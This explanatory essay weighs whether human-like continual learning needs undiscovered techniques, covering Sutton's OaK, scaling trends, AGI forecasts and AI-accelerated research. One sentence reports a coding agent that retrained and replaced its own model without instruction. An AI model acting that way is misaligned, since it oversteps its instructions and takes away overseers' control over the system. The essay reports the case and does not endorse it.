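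In OaK, all five steps would run at the same time, and the output of each would feed into the others. An agent that can plan with "go to the hallway" may notice patterns in where hallways lead, build features from them and set itself larger subtasks. In the 2022 experiments, the steps ran one after another.

### A step size for every weight

None of this works if learning a new option damages the old ones. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and says that the cure begins with the step size, the learning rate $\eta$ of ordinary gradient descent. Instead of one rate for the whole network, each weight would have its own. A simplified form of a rule that Sutton published in 1992 shows how a network could learn these rates:

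$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i\, g_i, \qquad \log\alpha_i \leftarrow \log\alpha_i - \mu\, g_i h_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the step size of weight $w_i$, $g_i$ is the gradient on the newest example, $h_i$ is a fading total of the weight's recent changes, and $\mu$ is a small constant. If the newest gradient would move the weight in the same direction as its recent changes, the steps were too small and $\alpha_i$ grows; if it would reverse those changes, $\alpha_i$ shrinks. Each new example is therefore a test of what the network learned from earlier ones, which is the meaning of "online cross-validation" in Amii's abstract.

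In the earlier two-weight example of forgetting, plain gradient descent on task B moved the weights from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1, although 1 and 2 would have suited both tasks. If the first weight's step size is a hundredth of the second's, training on B ends at about 1.02 and 1.98, which is nearly perfect for both. But the first weight must have acquired its small step size before B arrives, from earlier experience in which changing that weight made performance worse. And if task A itself changes later, the first weight will adapt slowly.

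Sutton would combine this with continual backpropagation, which keeps supplying a network with fresh random units. Javed, Sutton's former student, says developers couldn't apply the new algorithms to an existing model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned its step sizes along with everything else.

### What Sutton counts as unsolved

In his 2025 talk, Sutton said that some parts of OaK seemed done, while others would be done if networks could learn continually and learn their own step sizes. Some looked easy but had to wait for the other parts, and for some he had many ideas but no specific proposal. In the interview, he and Javed single out two problems, continual deep learning and finding the right abstractions. Finding abstractions is already a problem in the first of the five steps, because nobody has a reliable method for inventing features as useful as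 "in the hallway" in a complicated world.

He also told Sequoia Capital that the field had no examples of a system learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that there might be one. MuZero, from 2019, is an example. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the system had discovered itself. H-JEPA comes close to doing this, because its upper levels learned to discard information about a robot's legs and retain its position, although people chose the number of levels.

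Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build the architecture. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton thinks deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas" before it can support more ambitious goals. The lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible today, since keeping a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts.

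*Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (Cole, 2026) reports that the lab announced outside funding in November without disclosing the amount. Sequoia, which published the interview, is one of the investors. The announcements describe goals and backers, and the experimental evidence for OaK still comes from work done before the lab existed. The founders hope to have a much better method for continual deep learning within a couple of years.

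### Where the designs disagree

| | Systems A, B and M | OaK |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Observation, the learner's own actions, replayed memories | The agent's own experience, including what people tell it |
| Role of reward | Drives System B, with added rewards for exploration; a separate fitness score shapes the newborn | One signal defines the goal, and subtasks add bonuses to it |
| What is built in | The starting state of A and B, and all of M | General learning rules, but nothing about a particular world |
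| What exists | Strong versions of A and B, joined by hand in games and robotics | Planning with learned options in small grid worlds; continual backpropagation in modest networks |
| What is missing | A working M, rich and fast simulators, an affordable outer loop | Continual deep learning at scale, a way to invent good features |

The sharpest disagreement is about simulators. Dupoux and colleagues need them to simulate millions of childhoods, whereas Sutton holds that the real world is so complex that "any simulation of it is microscopic". In his view, an agent should plan in a simulator learned from its own experience, because it can then correct the simulator when a prediction fails. This is a good argument against training only in simulation, but a weaker one against using simulation to find a good starting point, since A and B would keep learning in the real world. A fixed M, however,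 could keep any flaws it acquired in simulation.

OaK has the opposite problem. An agent that needed 20,000 steps to understand two small rooms would need far more experience to understand a house, and on a real robot every step takes time and may break something. Sutton doesn't object in principle to starting with prior knowledge. He expects that people will eventually copy an experienced agent and let each copy continue learning from there, but the first agent still has to gain that experience itself.

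### Neither has worked at scale

System M is a proposed design, and the largest published demonstration of OaK's option-building steps uses a grid environment. Methods that succeed on small problems often fail on larger ones. For example, elastic weight consolidation worked on scrambled digit images and Atari games, but it hasn't enabled language models to learn continually.

Javed replies that a new approach has to get worse before it gets better, and that the big companies can't accept this because they are locked into a product. Neural networks did spend decades behind other methods before they had enough data and computing power. But the same defense could be made for any idea that never worked, so it explains the lack of evidence but isn't evidence that the approach works. A useful next result would be modest, such as a network of 100 million weights that learns from a single stream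 of text for months, keeps its old abilities, and improves relative to replay as it gets larger.

The two designs need different kinds of evidence. Much of the A-B-M design is a new arrangement of known parts, so a team could test it by adding a simple M to an existing robot system and checking whether the system then chooses its training better than engineers do. OaK depends on learning algorithms that don't yet work in large networks, and better integration won't make up for that.

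### Agents that manage without them

Language-model agents have improved a good deal with frozen weights. Since early 2025, METR's time horizons for software tasks have grown from under an hour to more than a working day. This is strong evidence against the view that language models are a dead end for planning or long tasks.

In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues proposed comparing people and machines by the number of trials each needs to learn a new video game. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra passed a version of this test when, with the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. It had no System M, unless one counts the program around it that saved its reasoning and compressed its history. Dupoux and colleagues also proposed comparing how many hours of speech people and machines need to acquire a language, and children still need far fewer.

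Defenders of the new designs can say that such agents adapt within a task and then lose most of what they gained. Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A robot with frozen weights could write itself a note that the sensors in its legs had failed, but the note wouldn't give it a new way of walking. An engineer could retrain it, which may be the better solution for a factory with a thousand identical robots but is a poor one for a single robot with an unusual fault.

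A language model could also take over some of M's work. SEAL's model already chooses how to train itself on a puzzle, and a coding agent in Irregular's experiments retrained and replaced its own model without being told to. An agent that can start training runs could decide when to consult notes, when to practice and when to change its weights. Its decisions might be poor, and letting M rewrite itself would remove the single fixed point of control that Dupoux and colleagues value. But a language model would start with the broad knowledge that millions of simulated childhoods are supposed to provide.

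Sutton's learning algorithms could likewise be useful without the rest of OaK. Javed thinks they would let a language model learn new things without catastrophic forgetting if it were trained with them from the start. A company could test this on a small model before deciding whether to give up pretraining. If it worked, a language model might well be the first product to benefit.

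## Does human-level adaptability need undiscovered techniques?

LeCun and Sutton both call large language models a dead end, and both want new ways of learning. Plenty of people who favor neither of their designs still agree that something is missing. Their reasoning usually comes down to this:

1. People have a certain ability, such as learning a trade over several months and keeping it.
2. Systems built with current methods lack this ability.
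3. Nobody can supply it by enlarging current methods or by combining them differently.
4. Therefore, a machine with this ability needs a technique that nobody has discovered yet.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and premise 1 hardly needs defending. Premise 2 has to be tested, and the tests go out of date quickly. In March 2026 a skeptic could have cited the ARC-AGI-3 games to support it, but by September leading models could play them. Premise 2 still holds for learning a trade and retaining it.

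The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is much harder to establish because it covers arrangements that nobody has tried. Ten known components allow 1,023 selections ($2^{10} - 1$), and twenty allow more than a million, even before counting the ways to connect and train them. Nobody can test every arrangement, so a defender of premise 3 needs a general reason why none could work, or at least a long record of serious attempts that failed.

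### How new is new?

Premise 3 also depends on what counts as a different technique and what counts as a recombination. The transformer, from 2017, is a good test case. In this kind of network, each token gathers information from the tokens before it through a weighted average:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

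For every token, the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each a list of $d$ numbers. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. In "the cup fell off the shelf and it broke", most of the weight for the token "it" can go to "cup".

Translation networks had used a learned average of this kind since 2014, but they still processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer kept the averaging and dropped the word-by-word processing, so it could train on every position in a text at once, which made very large training runs practical. Most of its other parts, including gradient descent, were already familiar.

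Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses even older techniques. Ronald Williams published the basic update in 1992, and programmers had been writing unit tests for decades. The new part was applying the two to a large pretrained language model, as DeepSeek did.

| Meaning of "new technique" | Transformer | RL with verifiable rewards | What premise 3 then claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: a component with no close forerunner | Probably not | No | No arrangement of known parts will work |
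| Moderate: an arrangement that nobody has yet made work | Yes | Yes | Today's systems won't get there just by growing |
| Loose: any improvement nobody has made yet | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing |

Under the strict meaning, two of the biggest advances of the past decade were not new techniques, so it is risky to assume that recombining existing techniques further won't be enough. The moderate meaning makes premise 3 quite plausible but weakens the conclusion, because engineers would only have to find a good arrangement, as they have done several times, not wait for an idea unlike any that exists. The argument fails if someone defends premise 3 in the moderate sense and then draws the strict conclusion.

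### What researchers believed in early 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed AI researchers for a report published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About 60% thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons at a human level.

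The first result, often cited in support of premise 3, supports only part of it, because a respondent who expected success from a new combination of known parts could also have doubted that scaling would be enough. The second result now looks less convincing. The respondents answered before general-purpose models proved major theorems with Lean as an outside tool, and nothing about those systems suggests that they are half symbolic. No later survey of similar size seems to have repeated the questions, so nobody knows how many of the 475 have changed their minds.

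### A proof that learning is intractable

A theorem would be much better evidence than a poll. In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof that learning human-like behavior from data is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows faster than any polynomial function of the problem's size.

They imagine an engineer with ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, free of errors, and she can use any learning method. She has to produce a program $A$, no longer than a given limit, that does slightly better than chance. In simplified form:

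$$\Pr\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviors, $B_s$ is the set of behaviors a person might show in that situation, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. If 4 of 1,000 behaviors would be human-like, guessing succeeds 0.4% of the time, and the engineer only has to do better than that.

The proof compares her task with a problem already known to be NP-hard. In that problem, someone receives a source of examples and has to decide whether some short program reproduces them perfectly or no short program does better than chance. If the engineer had a fast method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A score above chance would show that a good program exists. Her method would therefore solve the NP-hard problem quickly, which nearly all theorists believe is impossible.

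The reasoning is sound for learning in general. Suppose the right response to every situation is the output of a strong cipher with a secret key. A short program containing the key is always right, but nobody can work out the key from examples. The theorem covers cases like this, but it is hard to extend to people. In a reply the same year, Michael Guerzhoy argued that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviors are distributed. Human behavior has a particular structure, and nobody has shown that it is one of the hard cases. A repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in biases that make some patterns easier for a given network to learn.

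Language models already predict human writing far better than chance. They often choose the right next token from 130,000 options, where a random guess would almost always be wrong. This makes the cipher look like a poor model of human behavior. It doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how the required resources grow with the size of the problem, not about problems of any one size.

Even if the theorem applied to people, it would be an odd basis for the four-step argument. It covers every practical method of learning from data, including undiscovered ones. If it ruled out current methods, it would also rule out new ones, and searching for them would be pointless.

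### Copying a learner

Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, argues more narrowly that a system can't acquire the ability to learn continually by imitating someone who has it.

A network could be trained to predict the moves of a program that learns an Atari game over a million updates to its weights. If the network's own weights are then frozen, predicting how the program plays at the end of training would require computing the effect of those million updates. The only practical way to do that is to carry out something like the updates, and a system that does so is running a learning algorithm of its own. By the same reasoning, a language model could copy what an apprentice electrician says in her first week and what an expert says after ten years without acquiring the learning process that turns an apprentice into an expert.

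A 2022 result from DeepMind researchers led by Michael Laskin limits the argument. They trained a transformer on the complete practice histories of reinforcement learning programs, from their first attempts to their best. On new tasks of the same kind, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next with its weights frozen, so it had learned how to improve by imitation. But the tasks were small, and everything it learned about a new one had to fit in its input. Imitation can evidently teach a model to learn over a short period, but it has not produced comparable learning over months.

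Byrnes's claim is about imitation, but current models also train on reward. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten quoted him as saying that he wasn't commenting on whether developers could turn post-training into real continual learning, though he believes they can't. Premise 3 requires that belief to be true, and the argument about imitation doesn't establish it. SEAL, for instance, already uses reward to teach a model which updates to its own weights are useful, although the model still forgets.

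The same reader suggested an economic obstacle. A company that wanted a model to learn its business would need a separate copy of the weights, and would have to start over each time the developer released a better base model. If new models appear every few months, the learning may not pay for itself. This would explain why leading developers haven't deployed such systems, even if they are possible. But it fits poorly with the small experiments, where forgetting and loss of plasticity appear without any commercial pressure.

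### What enlarging has achieved

The scaling view denies premise 3 outright and holds that larger versions of existing systems will supply most or all of what is missing. Its original evidence is a regularity that Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported at OpenAI in 2020. When neither data nor network size gets in the way, a language model's prediction loss $L$ falls with the computing power $C$ used in training, roughly as

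$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67 after one tenfold increase and 2.38 after another. The gains shrink, but they have been regular enough for developers to plan by. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Now chief science officer at Anthropic, he published the company's loss curve alongside the recommendation.

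In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the models' effective number of choices for the next token fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

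The slow period before this apparent success for scaling is at least as informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of the enormous improvement in OpenAI's models over those years must therefore have come from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a cleaner comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

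So the 76% had some reason to doubt that enlarging pretraining alone would be enough. For nearly three years, the largest gains came from a new arrangement of known parts, which developers then enlarged. A more defensible view of scaling is that more computing power keeps producing gains as long as engineers keep finding good ways to use it, but anyone who holds this view already accepts that enlarging isn't enough by itself.

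The acceleration of 2026 may not be due only to scale either. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its held-out sample is small.

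Better data also contributes, and it is neither a larger system nor a new technique. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public datasets and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data reduced the computing needed 12-fold, and improvements in recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. But these runs used about 300,000 times less computing than DeepSeek's V3, so the results probably understate the benefit of better recipes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations do little in small models and help much more in large ones.

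The loss curves measure how well a network with frozen weights predicts a fixed collection of text, so they don't measure continual learning. A network could reach the lowest possible loss and still retain nothing new from one day to the next.

### Gaps that are closing and one that isn't

Khoja and Hiscott defend a more careful optimism by going through the missing abilities one at a time. Their best evidence is about vision. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, they scored 38.8% and 59.7%. The gap is weak support for premise 3 because it shrank this fast without any new technique.

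Khoja and Hiscott had less evidence to draw on for intuitive physics. When models had to judge whether the events in a video were physically possible, the best did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix this too, reasoning that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. That is a reasonable guess, but in October 2025 there was no trend to support it.

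GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so it had no trend either. Here the two writers rely partly on the developers' optimism. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested updating a model's weights while it works and spoke of "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now". A chief executive has obvious reasons to be optimistic, but existing experiments with add-on weights, replay and blocks that learn at different speeds make the remark credible.

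Khoja and Hiscott compare the advance that continual learning needs to the first reasoning models, which count as a recombination of existing techniques under the strict meaning in the table. If they are right, premise 3 is false in the strict sense and true in the moderate one.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses people who infer that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He grants that it needs one and asks what follows. He arranges the history of AI as a family tree and asks how recent the last common ancestor of AGI and today's language models will be. LeCun would put the split at the transformer, which is nine years old. Marcus would put it further back and combine deep learning with something else. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago.

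To estimate the wait for the next advance of each size, he uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a time will probably last about as long again. If the last such advance was $a$ years ago, a common form of the rule gives the chance of another within $t$ years as

$$P(t) = \frac{t}{a + t}$$

For an advance as large as the transformer, $a = 9$, so the chance reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine. For one as large as deep learning, $a = 16$, so it reaches 25% after a little over five years. These match the figures in the essay. Alexander concludes that even someone who expects a revolution should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, about when believers in language models expect AGI anyway.

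The estimate is rough, and it depends heavily on which event you count from. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between the multilayer network of 1967 and the deep learning of 2010. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer network, the rule would have given even odds of another advance by 1985, but the next one on the list came in 2010. The rule gives a wait that long a probability of about 21%, so the 34-year delay doesn't refute it, but the rule can't exclude another such delay either. On the other hand, if continual learning needs only an advance like the reasoning models of 2024, then $a = 2$, and the rule gives even odds within two years.

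The next big advance in machine learning may solve a problem other than adaptability. The transformer was a revolution, but it did nothing to help networks keep learning after release.

Alexander also argues that developers have little reason to take up risky ideas while enlarging their models still brings results. If progress stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while developers tried existing proposals, after which growth would resume from where it stopped. He adds that a new method wouldn't have to wait five years for sufficient hardware, as the transformer arguably did before ChatGPT, because the data centers now exist. This is persuasive about money and hardware, but it assumes that one of the existing proposals would work, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes that developers would notice the problem. If larger models keep getting better at everything except retaining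 what they learn, overall progress may never stall enough to force a search.

The main lesson survives these objections, because a technique can be necessary and still arrive soon. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that a new technique is needed. She gives AGI a 30% chance within five years if it is needed and 80% if it isn't. Her overall estimate is

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.45$$

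If she became certain that a new technique was needed, the estimate would fall to 30%.

### Letting AI look for the technique

Lindy's law assumes that research goes on much as before, which may no longer be true. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November post behind that report, puts the share in March at 23%. Success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

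Most of this work is carrying out research, not inventing methods. In an earlier September post of the same name, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In the most direct test of invention so far, by Owen and Bye, the new training methods that models came up with fell far short of a recent human one.

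Faster labor could still bring a discovery forward. In November, METR published the results of a close look inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

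A good alternative explanation for Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 is that the company may have been later than OpenAI in applying reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with new entries in 2026) that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and agents were too weak to help much. If AI labor had caused Anthropic's doubling, OpenAI might be expected to have sped up twice, yet each company shows only one such change. If the alternative explanation is right, the speed-up is further evidence of how much one good recombination of existing techniques can achieve, but little evidence about AI's ability to do research.

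Even very capable agents would speed up only part of the work. If agents do 80% of a research project ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole project goes

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

times as fast. With infinitely fast agents, the limit would be 5. The slow part could be human judgment or waiting for a large training run to finish. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as evidence against the most extreme form of this worry, because progress at Anthropic sped up while growth in its training compute did not. He still considers it plausible that computing will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

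Automated search also suits some kinds of technique better than others. Changes to pretraining are a natural target because an agent can try one on a small model and measure the loss within hours. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly from AI itself. Methods for continual learning are harder to evaluate because the decline in plasticity that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured took billions of tokens to appear even in small networks, and longer in larger ones. An automated researcher could run many such tests in parallel, but it would have trouble shortening any one of them.

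### Hassabis's shrinking forecast

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, holds both views that Alexander says are compatible. He told Big Technology that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. He said it wasn't yet clear whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but if pushed, he would guess not.

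Meanwhile his forecasts have become much shorter.

| Date in 2026 | Hassabis's forecast for AGI |
|---|---|
| January | A 50% chance by the end of the decade |
| February | Five to eight years |
| April | A very good chance within five years |
| June | Three to five years, give or take one |
| October | Two to three years |

The February figure comes from IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026), and the April and June figures come from a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Hassabis had also given three to five years in January 2025, and Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that outlets disagree about his earlier estimates. But the October forecast is clearly his shortest. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

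Hassabis doesn't seem to have announced that the gaps on his list have closed. In February, according to Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science*, he still said that systems couldn't plan over the longer term and sometimes failed at elementary mathematics despite winning Olympiad medals. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, had already objected that such a list is hard to reconcile with a forecast that AGI will arrive soon. Most of these problems are decades old. The essay's author suggests forecasting each one separately, and expects most people would then predict later dates for AGI.

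The suggestion is useful, but the arithmetic can mislead. If five gaps each have an 80% chance of closing within three years, the chance that all five close is only 33% ($0.8^5$) if they are independent, which they probably aren't. A system that could keep learning would also get better at planning, and one improvement in training often helps with several weaknesses. If all the gaps depended on the same discovery, the chance would stay at 80%. The true probability is presumably somewhere in between, so Hassabis's forecast is optimistic but not incoherent.

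### The Einstein test

Hassabis has also proposed a test for coming up with new ideas, the ability he considers most clearly missing. In Kanchwala's account, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes another version, in which the system would have only knowledge from before 1901 and would need to produce what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

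The two versions differ in difficulty. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, which is the starting point of general relativity. A system trained on everything up to that year would begin with an important hint.

Either version would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a system might fail because it never learned to reason well rather than because it lacked originality. A single footnote written after that date could reveal the answer if it slipped into the training data. The developers also know the answer, and could unintentionally steer the system toward it through the questions they choose to ask.

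Readers of Alexander's essay discussed a similar ability called "hyperpolation", which means extending a pattern into a dimension that the data doesn't contain, rather than continuing it along the same line. One reader thought that language models are systematically bad at this and that scaling won't help. Another replied that people also find it harder than ordinary extrapolation, so a weakness here doesn't show that current methods are inadequate. Evidence from mathematics has since shifted toward the second reader's view. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture relied on a construction that surprised a specialist, though a person posed the question.

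The Einstein test is too strict a standard for human-level adaptability, since almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed it. It also doesn't test the ability in the first premise. A model with frozen weights might derive general relativity in one long session and retain none of it the next day. An apprentice electrician needs that ability even though she invents nothing, because she has to remember on Thursday what her supervisor corrected on Monday.
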